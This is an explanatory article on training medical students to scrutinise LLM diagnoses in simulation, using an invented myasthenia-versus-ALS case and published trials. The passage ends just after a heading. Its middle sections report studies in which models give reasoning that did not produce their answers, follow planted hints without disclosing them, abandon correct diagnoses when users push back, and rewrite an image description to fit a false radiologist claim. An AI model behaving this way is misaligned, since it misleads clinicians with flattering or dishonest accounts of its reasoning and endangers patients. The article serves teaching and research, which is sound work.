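# Training medical students to question an AI system's diagnostic reasoning in simulation

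## What it means to question an AI's diagnosis

Medical students learn to question an AI system's diagnostic reasoning by working through an invented case, receiving a diagnosis and supporting reasons from the system, and deciding how much of it to accept. The system is usually a large language model (LLM), which produces text in response to a written request. An LLM used this way is a form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, risk estimate or recommendation for a particular patient. Teachers run the exercise in simulation, where they can make the AI's answer wrong on purpose without harming a patient.

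Students need this teaching because clinical work is changing. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes clinicians moving from making decisions to reviewing AI output, and cautions that people do not always review well or consistently. There is little direct evidence that training makes students better reviewers. Much of what researchers know comes from related experiments, many of them with qualified doctors.

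*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore, Pakistan, in which one case shows what reviewing an AI's diagnosis involves. The fictional patient was a 55-year-old woman with trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that grew worse through the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the junction between nerve and muscle. The AI diagnosed amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which kills the nerve cells that control movement. As evidence, it cited an electromyogram, a recording of the electrical activity in muscle, that the physicians had never received.

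A planted error is a mistake that researchers or teachers deliberately put into the AI's output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of such errors by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. The 44 participants were qualified physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, and each had 75 minutes for six written cases. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The other half could consult recommendations with errors in three of the six cases, and they reasoned less accurately. Consulting the AI was optional, but about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest from the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

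ALS was a plausible wrong answer, since it also causes weakness and can begin with trouble swallowing. The error was serious because patients with ALS usually die within three to five years, whereas myasthenia gravis responds to treatment. A physician or student can test the answer in three ways.

**Checking the facts** means comparing every finding in the AI's answer with the patient's record. The answer cites an electromyogram, for example, but the record contains no such test. A beginner who is willing to reread the record can do this as well as a neurologist.

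**Checking the inference** means asking whether the cited findings, if true, favour this diagnosis over its rivals. If the electromyogram had existed and had shown damage to the motor nerves, it would have counted towards ALS, but the AI would still have had to account for the antibodies and for weakness that varies with the time of day. Mentioning an electrical test does not by itself favour either disease, because neurologists use such tests for both. *Myasthenia gravis* (Juel and Massey, 2007) lists repetitive nerve stimulation and single-fibre electromyography among the investigations that support a diagnosis of myasthenia. The antibodies are strong evidence for myasthenia but not proof, because they occasionally turn up in people who do not have it.

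**Checking the conclusion against the patient** means putting the AI's reasons aside and asking whether the diagnosis fits the person. In the form of myasthenia that affects the eyes, drooping of the eyelids usually gets worse towards evening and improves with sleep or rest, according to *Antibody-Related Mechanisms in Ocular Diseases*. *Extreme Tolerance of Extraocular Muscles to Diseases and Aging* explains that in ALS the muscles that move the eyes cause virtually no symptoms even at a late stage, because the nerve cells that drive them resist the disease. The nerve that controls most of these muscles also controls the one that lifts the upper eyelid, so the drooping lids are the sign that ALS explains worst. A student at the bedside could ask whether the lids recover after a nap, have the patient look upwards for a minute and watch whether they sink, or hold an ice pack against them,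 since cold briefly improves the droop in myasthenia.

An answer can pass one of these checks and fail another. If the AI had diagnosed myasthenia and cited the same nonexistent electromyogram, its conclusion would have fitted the patient, but its evidence would still have been false. An answer can also cite only real findings but omit the one about the eyelids. A bad reason doesn't prove a diagnosis wrong, particularly since the reasons an AI system gives may not be the ones that produced its answer.

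### How clinicians reason, and what students lack

Checking the facts takes care, but the other two checks draw on the same abilities as diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, summarises the dominant account of those abilities, dual-process theory. The theory describes a fast, intuitive mode for recognising patterns and a slow, analytical mode for forming and testing hypotheses. Experts use both, recognising a likely disease quickly and then checking it deliberately, and part of their expertise is knowing when to switch.

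Much of the knowledge behind quick recognition takes the form of illness scripts, which are stored outlines that link who tends to get a disease, what goes wrong in the body, and how the patient looks and feels. A script for myasthenia gravis might include that the disease is rare, affecting about one person in 5,000; that antibodies attack the muscle's side of the nerve-muscle junction, so the muscle tires with use; and that the eyelids droop, vision doubles, and rest helps. A script for ALS might include that motor nerve cells die, that weakness advances without coming and going, and that the eyes are spared. A clinician who knows both scripts sees the conflict in the Lahore case almost without effort.

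A student may know neither disease, or may have memorised both for an examination without ever meeting a patient with either. That student has nothing to compare with the AI's complete, confidently worded answer. Sánchez suggests that this matters more for diagnosis than for some other uses of AI. When software marks a suspicious spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can look at the spot, but checking an LLM's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis that no trial has yet tested. If it is right, a student who cannot make the diagnosis will also struggle to check it.

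Advice to "slow down and think" therefore has limits. Sánchez reports that knowledge gaps contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as biases in thinking do, and that training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent benefit. A student who has never learned that ALS spares the eyes can think about the case for an hour and still accept the AI's answer. People can also hold only about four items in mind at once, which limits how many entries of a differential diagnosis (the ranked list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms and signs) they can weigh under time pressure.

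Nguyen (2024) argues in *ChatGPT in Medical Education*, an editorial with no new data, that students are easier to mislead than doctors because they lack experience, doubt their own skills and have grown up comfortable with technology. A mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews offers some support from qualified doctors. Wrong suggestions misled the least experienced radiologists most, though they also misled many of the most experienced. Over time, trainees who treat LLMs as answer engines may also become less able to generate and revise a differential diagnosis, according to *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, a review that draws here largely on viewpoints and surveys. A student who leaves the diagnosing to an AI during the years when illness scripts should form would have fewer of them to check the AI against.

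### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

Psychologists studying aviation first described automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice over contrary evidence or to miss what the machine did not flag. In a discussion of hiring software, *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which treats the bias as a shortcut: people use the machine's cue instead of looking for information and thinking it through. People who follow wrong advice make an error of commission, as when a student writes "ALS" on the strength of the AI's answer. People who overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning of it make an error of omission, as when a student never examines the eyelids because the AI's answer did not mention them.

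Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both in medical students. They gave 120 students in the final two years of Australian medical degrees nine invented patients each and a simulated prescribing system, which used pop-up alerts and no LLM. Every case included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. In some cases an alert correctly identified it, in some there were no alerts, and in others the software missed it and warned against a safe medicine.

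| What the students did | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine (omission) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe medicine (commission) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Students did much better with correct alerts, but worse with incorrect alerts than with none. They could have caught the errors, because the researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally incorrect and that they should always double-check, and they could open a standard drug reference from the prescribing screen. The warning was plainly not enough, though the experiment cannot measure how much it helped because every student received it. Opening the reference is not a complete remedy either. Lyell and colleagues point to earlier studies in which some people followed wrong advice after looking at all the information that contradicted it, an effect known as "looking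 but not seeing".

The word "automation" may be too narrow. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and the physicians' accuracy fell to a similar extent in both cases. This suggests that a student learning to question an AI is partly learning to question advice in general, including a senior colleague's.

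Automation bias is a tendency in a person, while researchers use "reliance" to describe how a person responds to AI advice in a particular case. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

A well-known example of over-reliance comes from the reading of heart tracings. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious disease consultation, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients then received unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting.

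Under-reliance gets less attention, but it also harms patients. In the 8.3% of cases where Lyell's students missed the dangerous medicine despite a correct alert, they saw the warning, overrode it and prescribed the drug anyway. Something similar may have happened in a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, and those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One explanation that Goh and colleagues offer, but did not test, is that physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. Poor prompting could also explain the gap.

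The Lahore trial shows why appropriate reliance requires telling sound suggestions from wrong ones, rather than distrusting them all. In the group with planted errors, three of the AI's six suggestions were wrong. A physician who rejected all six would have handled only three correctly, the same number as one who accepted them all. The physician who rejected everything might still reach some of the right diagnoses unaided, but a student with few illness scripts would be less likely to do so.

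Some doctors doubt that human review helps at all. An August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, reported by Medical Economics, argued that where AI alone consistently outperforms people, it also outperforms people and AI working together. If that held across all of medicine, teaching students to question the AI would make care worse. But the argument depends on the AI having the relevant information, and an AI used through a chat window has only what someone noticed and typed. *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning*, EMJ's report on a 2026 paper in *Science*, notes that the researchers still counted bedside assessment among the things that are difficult for current systems. The case for training is therefore strongest for teaching students to check the AI's diagnosis against the patient, whom they can observe and question themselves.

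Appropriate reliance describes results, and a student can get the right result by luck. Sánchez proposes the term "calibrated reliance" for the habit that should produce it. Clinicians with this habit think of possible diagnoses before looking at the AI's answer, weigh that answer alongside the other evidence, and look into any disagreement. At the other end of Sánchez's continuum, clinicians anchor on the AI's answer and defer to it when they disagree. Sánchez does not claim that either approach has a proven effect on patients.

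### Why teachers use simulation

A simulation session has three parts. In the briefing, the teacher explains the task, the setting and the tools. In the scenario, students work through the case. In the debriefing, a guided discussion, they examine what they did and why. The experiment by Lyell and colleagues followed the same order, though its purpose was research. Students watched a video on the prescribing system, were told to take the same care as with a real patient, worked through the cases, and had a debriefing at the end. Teaching requires a fuller debriefing, because the student who accepted ALS needs to work out which check would have exposed the error.

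The simulated patient can be an actor, a mannequin or a case on a computer. An actor can describe swallowing that gets harder by dinner time and answer questions the teacher didn't expect, but cannot easily produce a drooping eyelid. A mannequin's pulse and breathing can change in response to the student's actions. A computer case presents the history, examination and test results, and is easy to repeat. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes one such case, a web application with a built-in AI chatbot that second-year medical students used after an introductory lecture. The AI can also be used during the consultation. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians received spoken suggestions while they were still questioning the patient and forming hypotheses.

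The form of a simulation determines which checks a student can practise. A written case works well for checking the AI's facts and inferences, because everything its answer should be based on is on the page. It works less well for checking the answer against the patient, because the text already reports signs, such as drooping eyelids, that the student would otherwise have to notice.

Simulation suits this skill because the teacher knows the right answer. On a hospital ward, the true diagnosis may take weeks to emerge, and until then nobody can tell a student whether rejecting the AI's advice was wise. Establishing the right answer for a simulation takes work. In the prescribing study, a panel of doctors and pharmacists advised on the cases, a specialist physician reviewed them, and a pharmacist independently rated how dangerous each planted prescription was. The teacher also controls when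 the AI errs. A live LLM may give two students different answers to the same request, but a prepared answer shows both the same mistake. The teacher can also repeat the case with the AI wrong one time and right the next, which is the only way to tell whether a student weighs the advice or has simply learned to refuse it.

An LLM can also play the patient in a medical simulation or mark the student's performance, but these roles train other skills because the LLM doesn't offer a diagnosis for the student to examine. Using an LLM as the patient in an exercise where students also question an AI's diagnosis adds a risk. An LLM playing the woman with drooping eyelids might invent a symptom, and the student would then face an error that the teacher hadn't planted.

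Simulation is weakest at reproducing how rarely a good system fails. The Lahore researchers put errors into half of one group's cases. An hour of teaching has room for only a few cases, and at least one must contain a mistake, so errors are common. In practice, by contrast, AHRQ describes automation complacency, in which people monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones, and grow less vigilant as correct answers accumulate. A student who finds the false electromyogram in a session where errors are common has shown the ability to check, but a short session cannot show whether that student would still check after two hundred correct answers.

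## What tests of AI systems show about questioning them

A student who doubts the ALS diagnosis in the Lahore case might ask the AI why it chose ALS, or tell it that myasthenia looks more likely. The student would expect a senior doctor to give the reasons behind the diagnosis and to change it only for a good reason, but can't safely expect either from an LLM. Researchers tested LLMs on both in 2025 and 2026, mostly with exam questions and published cases. Except where noted, no students or doctors took part, so the results describe the AI systems, not their users.

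### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Researchers call an AI's written reasoning faithful if it reflects what determined the answer, whether or not the answer is correct. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) illustrates the difference between faithfulness and accuracy with a student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. That student will often be right, but not when the diagnosis depends on a subtle sign in the heart tracing.

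An explanation can be complete and correct without having caused the answer, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out, so close reading cannot settle whether it is faithful. Researchers therefore change the question and see whether the answer changes too. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and had to support every step with words copied from the question. The researchers then blanked out the copied words, one step at a time, and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

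Bolla and colleagues ran a similar test on six other models with 150 questions. Removing a clinical concept that a model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed heart. GPT-4o-mini cited both the facial features and the heart defect as reasons for its answer. Removing the heart defect changed the answer, but removing the facial features did not.

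The other 77% of reasons may still have been true, because most cases contain several clues to the same disease. In the Lahore case, a neurologist who never saw the antibody result would still suspect myasthenia from the eyelids and the weakness that grew through the day, yet the antibodies would be a good reason for the diagnosis. Overlapping clues may also explain why removing a cited concept changed wrong answers more often (39.8%) than right ones (21.2%). Right answers are most common on easy questions, which may contain more overlapping clues. Bolla and colleagues suspect instead that the models reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

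In a second experiment, Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option in 74% of questions, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, but those from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did, so a reader would have seen only a medical argument for the wrong answer. Overlapping clues cannot explain these results. They are not very surprising, because developers train these models to follow what users write, but a student who types "I suspect ALS" is giving much the same kind of hint.

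Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, altered clinical details instead of deleting them, such as by changing "acute" to "chronic" or swapping the patient's sex. In 72.9% of cases, the reasoning did not reflect the new detail and the answer stayed the same. When asked how to prevent chronic mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B reasoned about the acute kind and named the drug for that. Two clinicians checked a sample of the altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so most of the unchanged answers were not errors. The problem was that the reasoning did not match the altered question. Most of the models were small ones that anyone can download, and the 72.9% does not cover commercial models, whose reasoning the researchers could not see.

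An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. If the AI's reply to "Why ALS?" mentions a real finding that the student overlooked, that finding matters to the diagnosis even if it played no part in producing the AI's answer. But the student cannot treat a persuasive argument as a sign that the AI reasoned well. People with little medical knowledge may find this especially hard. Afolabi and colleagues also had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the three models' replies to patients' questions. The physicians rated some models clearly above others, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well. The researchers excluded medical students, so the experiment doesn't show which group students resemble. Physicians can be persuaded too. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which explanations containing errors made physicians more likely to agree with an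 AI's diagnosis.

### What happens when the user disagrees

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the evidence. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured it in nine models with 1,391 cases. Another LLM played a patient who insisted on a diagnosis for three turns without adding a symptom or test result. When the patient's diagnosis was wrong, the models adopted it as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. In a comparison condition, where the patient expressed mild doubt without proposing a diagnosis, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations.

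Some of those changes may have been improvements, since many of the cases were hard and the models often started with a wrong answer. But when the patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis, every model became less accurate on the exam-style cases. The two newest models were the most resistant. When the patient's wrong diagnosis was close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. However, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of those conversations, often to something the patient had not suggested. Manoranjan and colleagues had switched off extended reasoning, a setting in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, so a student who leaves it on may see different behaviour.

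Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, found much lower rates in 1.2 million trials of five downloadable models. When a model first answered correctly and the user then made a false claim, the model reversed its answer in 6.99% of trials. When the false claim came with the original question, the models endorsed it in 2.53%. Much of the gap between the two studies is probably because the user objected only once and the questions had settled factual answers, which models are less likely to abandon than a diagnosis in an ambiguous case.

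The user's stated role also mattered. Models reversed a correct answer in 8.15% of trials when the user claimed to be a medical student, compared with 5.05% for a layperson. After adjusting for differences between questions and models, Ping and colleagues estimated that the odds of a reversal were 2.19 times as high for the student as for the layperson. They also examined the written reasoning of two models. Reversals were rare when little of the reasoning went back over the model's earlier answer, but occurred about 77% of the time when more than 40% of it did. This is only an association, and the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but asking "Are you sure?" does invite a model to go back over its earlier answer.

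A model that never changed its answer would be no better, because users are sometimes right. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested for both failures in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. After a model chose a diagnosis, a simulated clinician argued for either the right diagnosis or a plausible wrong one.

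| Model | Changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one | Changed a right diagnosis to the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5, lowest reasoning setting | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, higher reasoning settings | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3-80B, reasoning version | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o changed its answer to agree with the clinician almost every time, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the clinician was right. GPT-5 with more reasoning rarely changed its answer, but it was about four times as likely to do so when the clinician was right as when the clinician was wrong. Its agreement was therefore some evidence that the clinician was right, though its disagreement was only weak evidence that the clinician was wrong.

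No style of argument worked safely across models. GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting dropped right answers more often when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong diagnosis (45.7%) than when the clinician only asserted it (16.5%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped them less often with reasons (42.9%) than without (73.9%). Students therefore can't assume that one model will respond to a challenge the way another did.

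The user's opinion can also shape the AI's first answer. Lopez and colleagues showed the models a clinician's differential diagnosis and told them to do their own analysis. The proportion of the models' lists with at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. When the clinician's list omitted the right diagnosis, the models became less likely to include it, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 for GPT-4o. Some models with extended reasoning barely changed. Adding a sentence in which the clinician admitted being unsure reversed the decline in the three models the researchers tested with it.

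For models that conform easily to a user's view, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's answer before telling it one's own. Students can do this and still record a diagnosis and reasons before they see the AI's, as long as they write them on paper and keep them out of the chat.

When an AI model changes its answer, it can also change its description of the image to match. In a small pilot, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) gave four Claude models 20 medical images, each with a yes-or-no question, then presented a false finding that they attributed to a radiologist. The most advanced of the four, Claude Opus 5, abandoned 10 of its 13 correct answers. On one chest image, it first described the diaphragm as normally domed, with no sign of overinflated lungs. After the false claim, it described the same lungs as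 overexpanded and the dome as lost. The models' written reasons almost never mentioned a conflict with the radiologist's claim.

When the same false findings came from an image-analysis tool, Claude Opus 5 abandoned only one correct answer in 13. The radiologist's claim appeared as text in the conversation and the tool's as software output, so the word "radiologist" may not have caused the difference. But the experiment shows that an AI's description of an image can change while the image stays the same. If a student tells the AI that a scan looks abnormal and the AI then describes an abnormality, that description is not independent confirmation.

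### Questions that give the student something to check

These results suggest that students should ask for information they can check against the record, a reference book or the patient. The table applies this inference to the Lahore case. None of the tests of models directly compared the questions in the table.

| What the student types | What the reply is worth |
|---|---|
| List the findings that support ALS and quote the line of the record for each. | The student can look for every line. The electromyogram has none. |
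| Which of this patient's findings does ALS explain badly? | The student can confirm each finding at the bedside and look up whether ALS causes it. |
| What sign would best separate ALS from myasthenia? | The student can check the sign in a reference, then examine the patient for it. |
| Why did you choose ALS? | The facts in the reply are open to checking, but the argument may have had no part in the answer. |
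| Are you sure? | The answer may change, or stay the same, with no new evidence either way. |
| I think it's myasthenia. Do you agree? | The student's own suggestion may have produced the agreement. |

An LLM can invent a quotation as easily as it can invent a test, but a student with the record open can spot a false quotation in seconds. The second and third questions are harder for the student, who has to know or find out whether the AI's claims about the two diseases are true. These two questions also turn the conversation towards the eyelids.

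A student can also use the researchers' deletion test. Suppose an AI diagnoses myasthenia and calls the antibodies decisive. The student opens a new conversation, because the old one contains the AI's first answer and anything the student said about it, then enters the case without the antibodies and asks again. If the answer is unchanged, the AI did not need the antibodies to reach it, perhaps because the other clues were enough. The student needs to repeat the test a few times, because the models that Bolla and colleagues tested did not always give the same answer to the same question.

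Checking an AI's answer with a second AI is less reliable than it seems. In Bolla and colleagues' tests, pairs of models chose the same answer about 81% of the time, but only 8.8% of the concepts they cited overlapped. Two models that give the same answer for unrelated reasons may share a shortcut, so the student still has to check each reason.

### How well current models perform

How much effort a disagreement with an AI system deserves depends partly on how often the AI is right, which varies with the task. *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* (ICT&health, 2025) reports on a test of ten leading models by Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues. They used script concordance testing, which assesses trainees on how a new piece of information should change a suspected diagnosis. The models matched junior medical students but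 scored below senior residents and fully qualified specialists. Irrelevant details in particular misled the models, which worked them into the explanation where an experienced doctor would ignore them.

In a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026, Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School and colleagues found a related weakness when they gave 29 written cases to 21 models, including versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), the models generally named the right final diagnosis but did worse at producing a differential diagnosis, because they settled on a single answer too early. Models built for reasoning were only slightly better. For a student, this means a disease missing from the AI's list may still be possible.

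Models look stronger when they manage a whole case. Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to a commercial virtual-patient program that medical students use for training. The model questioned the patient, ordered tests, read images, listened to recordings and gave treatment under time pressure. The four cases were pneumonia, stroke, heart failure and low blood sugar. The model did as well as or better than medical students, who had completed more than 14,000 runs, on case completion, speed and diagnostic accuracy. It communicated less with the patient than the students or the one emergency physician who served as the expert. Because these are common emergencies and the program supplied the signs, the results are weak evidence of how the model would handle a rare disease whose main clue is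 an eyelid sign that nobody has mentioned.

The researchers also found that the model's stated confidence roughly matched how often it was right. But Maximin Lange of King's College London told Managed Healthcare Executive that models gave the same confidence scores to textbook cases as to patients unlike any in their training data. Students therefore can't assume that an AI's confidence score will fall when a case is unfamiliar to it.

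Newer models may have narrowed some of these gaps. In October 2026, Bokov and colleagues compared eight models' second opinions on published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-5.6-Sol scored highest on every measure, including differential diagnosis, use of facts and safety. The researchers scored the opinions with an AI judge they had calibrated against physicians' ratings. They did not include doctors or students in the comparison, so the ranking doesn't show whether any of the models now reasons like a specialist.

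### What a disagreement is worth

Suppose that the AI is right in 90% of cases and the student in 60%, and that their errors are independent. The numbers are invented, though a large lead for the AI is realistic on many written cases. Out of 1,000 patients, the results would be:

| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 540 | 360 |
| AI wrong | 60 | 40 |

Only the AI is right in 360 cases, only the student is right in 60, and both are wrong in the remaining 40. If they always make the same mistake in those 40, they disagree in 420 cases, and the AI is right in 86% of them and the student in 14%. If they always make different mistakes, they disagree in 460 cases, and the AI is right in 78% and the student in 13%. Either way, when they disagree, the AI is six times as likely as the student to be right. With no other information, a student who always deferred to the AI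 would be right far more often than one who always refused.

But the student usually has other evidence. Suppose the student suspects myasthenia, the AI has answered ALS, and the student asks the patient to look upwards for a minute to see whether the eyelids sink. If this happens in 80% of patients with myasthenia and 8% of patients with ALS, the sign is ten times as likely with myasthenia, so seeing it multiplies the odds of myasthenia over ALS by ten. Odds of 6 to 1 for ALS become 10 to 6 for myasthenia, a probability of about 62%.

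Of the 420 patients about whom the student and the AI disagree, the student is right about 60 and the AI about 360. The lids sink in 48 of the 60 and in about 29 of the 360. If the lids stay up, the odds are about 28 to 1 that the AI is right. A student who examines the lids, keeps their own diagnosis if the lids sink, and accepts the AI's if they don't is right in about 379 of the 420 cases, compared with 360 for always deferring to the AI and 60 for never deferring.

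The sign justifies switching to the student's diagnosis only if it is strong evidence that the student hasn't already counted. If it were only three times likelier under the student's diagnosis than under the AI's, the AI's diagnosis would still be favored by 2 to 1, which is a reason to look for more evidence before switching. And if the student suspected myasthenia because the lids had already drooped during the examination, counting the sign again would overstate the evidence for myasthenia.

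Independence means that the AI is right 90% of the time whether or not the student is. In practice, some cases are hard for everyone. If the student were right in only 30% of the cases that the AI got wrong, and their overall accuracies stayed the same, the odds favoring the AI in a disagreement would rise to 11 to 1. If the AI failed mainly because nobody had typed in a sign that the student had seen, the student might be right in 90% of its failures, and the odds would fall to about 4 to 1. Sycophancy also breaks independence. Once the student's diagnosis is in the chat, the AI's answer partly reflects the student's own opinion, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right.

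Simulation also changes the odds. In the Lahore trial, one group saw errors in half the cases, so the AI was right 50% of the time. With that AI, the odds in a disagreement would favour the student in this example by 3 to 2. The student could do well by ignoring the AI, but this habit would fail badly with an AI that was right 90% of the time. Examining the eyelids works in both settings. If they sink, the odds favour the student, by 15 to 1 in the simulation and 10 to 6 with the more accurate AI. If they stay up, the odds favour the AI, by about 3 to 1 and 28 to 1 respectively.

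## Experiments that give students and doctors wrong AI advice

The eyelid calculation assumed a student who examines the patient and gives the sign its proper weight. Researchers test what people actually do by showing them a wrong AI answer and comparing their decisions with those made when the answer is right or absent. These experiments measure susceptibility, meaning how often wrong advice changes a decision under the experimental conditions.

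### How researchers plant an error

To measure the effect of wrong AI advice, researchers can give everyone the same case and decide at random who sees the wrong answer. Suppose they instead attached the false ALS diagnosis to the Lahore case and a correct diagnosis to a case of pneumonia. Participants would probably do worse on the Lahore case, but it is also the harder of the two, so nobody could tell how much of the difference the AI had caused. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, assigned the wrong advice at random to 20 radiology residents (doctors training as specialists). Each of 15 invented breast-imaging cases had two versions, one with a sensible AI estimate of the cancer risk and one with an estimate that pointed the wrong way. Every resident saw one version of each case.

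Many researchers also ask participants for an answer before showing them the AI's. They can then count how many people switched from a right answer to a wrong one, since group averages would hide these switches. But people change their minds on a second look even without advice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents changed their rating of the breast in 9.7% of mammogram readings after seeing an AI's output, and their confidence level in 19.2%. No group took a second look without the AI, so it may not have caused all of these changes.

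Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion may also make people harder to sway. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, randomly varied the order in two experiments using photographs of skin. When the AI was wrong, both lay people and primary care doctors did worse if they saw its suggestion before giving their own answer.

Participants' knowledge about the AI also matters. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) invented the AI's answers in their Swedish study of ear infections, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, without telling participants beforehand. The students in the prescribing experiment, by contrast, knew that the alerts were sometimes wrong. People warned this way may look for errors they would otherwise miss.

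### Misleading explanations and students who were guessing

The planted-error trial closest to the subject of AI reasoning is by Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. They randomised 111 medical students, who had finished their foundational courses but not begun their main hospital placements, to three groups of 37. All the students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing examination. One group had no help, one read correct AI-generated explanations, and one read misleading explanations of similar length and format, many of which built a wrong conclusion on true premises. *AACE Endocrine AI*, a news service for endocrinologists, reported these results:

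| | No explanation | Correct explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Wrong answers that matched the option the misleading explanation promoted | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Mean confidence (three-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Both kinds of explanation made students more confident, including when they were wrong. The groups differed in confidence calibration, which is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Students given correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, while students given misleading explanations were about equally confident in both. The misled students therefore could not have used doubt to decide which answers to look up.

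The control group's 21% looks like guessing. Questions of this kind usually have four or five options, so guessing would score about 25% or 20%. *AACE Endocrine AI* doesn't state the number of options, but the control group's errors suggest five. A quarter of their wrong answers were the promoted option, which is the rate expected from guessing among five options. With four options, it would have been a third. The control students therefore chose the right answer in 21% of questions and the promoted wrong answer in about 20%, which suggests that they couldn't tell the two apart.

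The 12-point drop in accuracy understates how much the misleading explanations influenced students, because accuracy was already near the level of guessing and had little room to fall. Students shown these explanations answered 91% of questions wrongly. They chose the promoted option in 70% of those wrong answers, or about 64% of all their answers, compared with 20% in the control group. On the most persuasive items, 82% of students chose the promoted answer, compared with 18% of the control group. On the less persuasive items, the figures were 42% and 23%.

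The result for correct explanations is harder to understand. Accuracy could have risen by almost 80 points. If students had followed the correct explanations as readily as the misleading ones, they would have answered about 64% of the questions correctly, but they answered 23% correctly. Perhaps the misleading explanations argued for a particular option, while the correct ones set out the relevant medicine without pointing as clearly to an answer. In an editorial on the trial, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) suggest that learners gain shallower knowledge from fluent, ready-made answers. That might explain why students learned little from the explanations, but not why they failed to copy a correct answer in front of them.

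Teng and colleagues conclude that, for beginners doing this task, AI falsehoods harm more than correct guidance helps. The harm is well supported, since students who don't know the material can base their answers on a plausible wrong explanation. The claim that correct guidance helps less depends on the puzzling result for correct explanations, and other students have benefited from AI. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial, students with an LLM diagnosed more accurately than either students without one or the LLM alone.

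### A test with students who knew more

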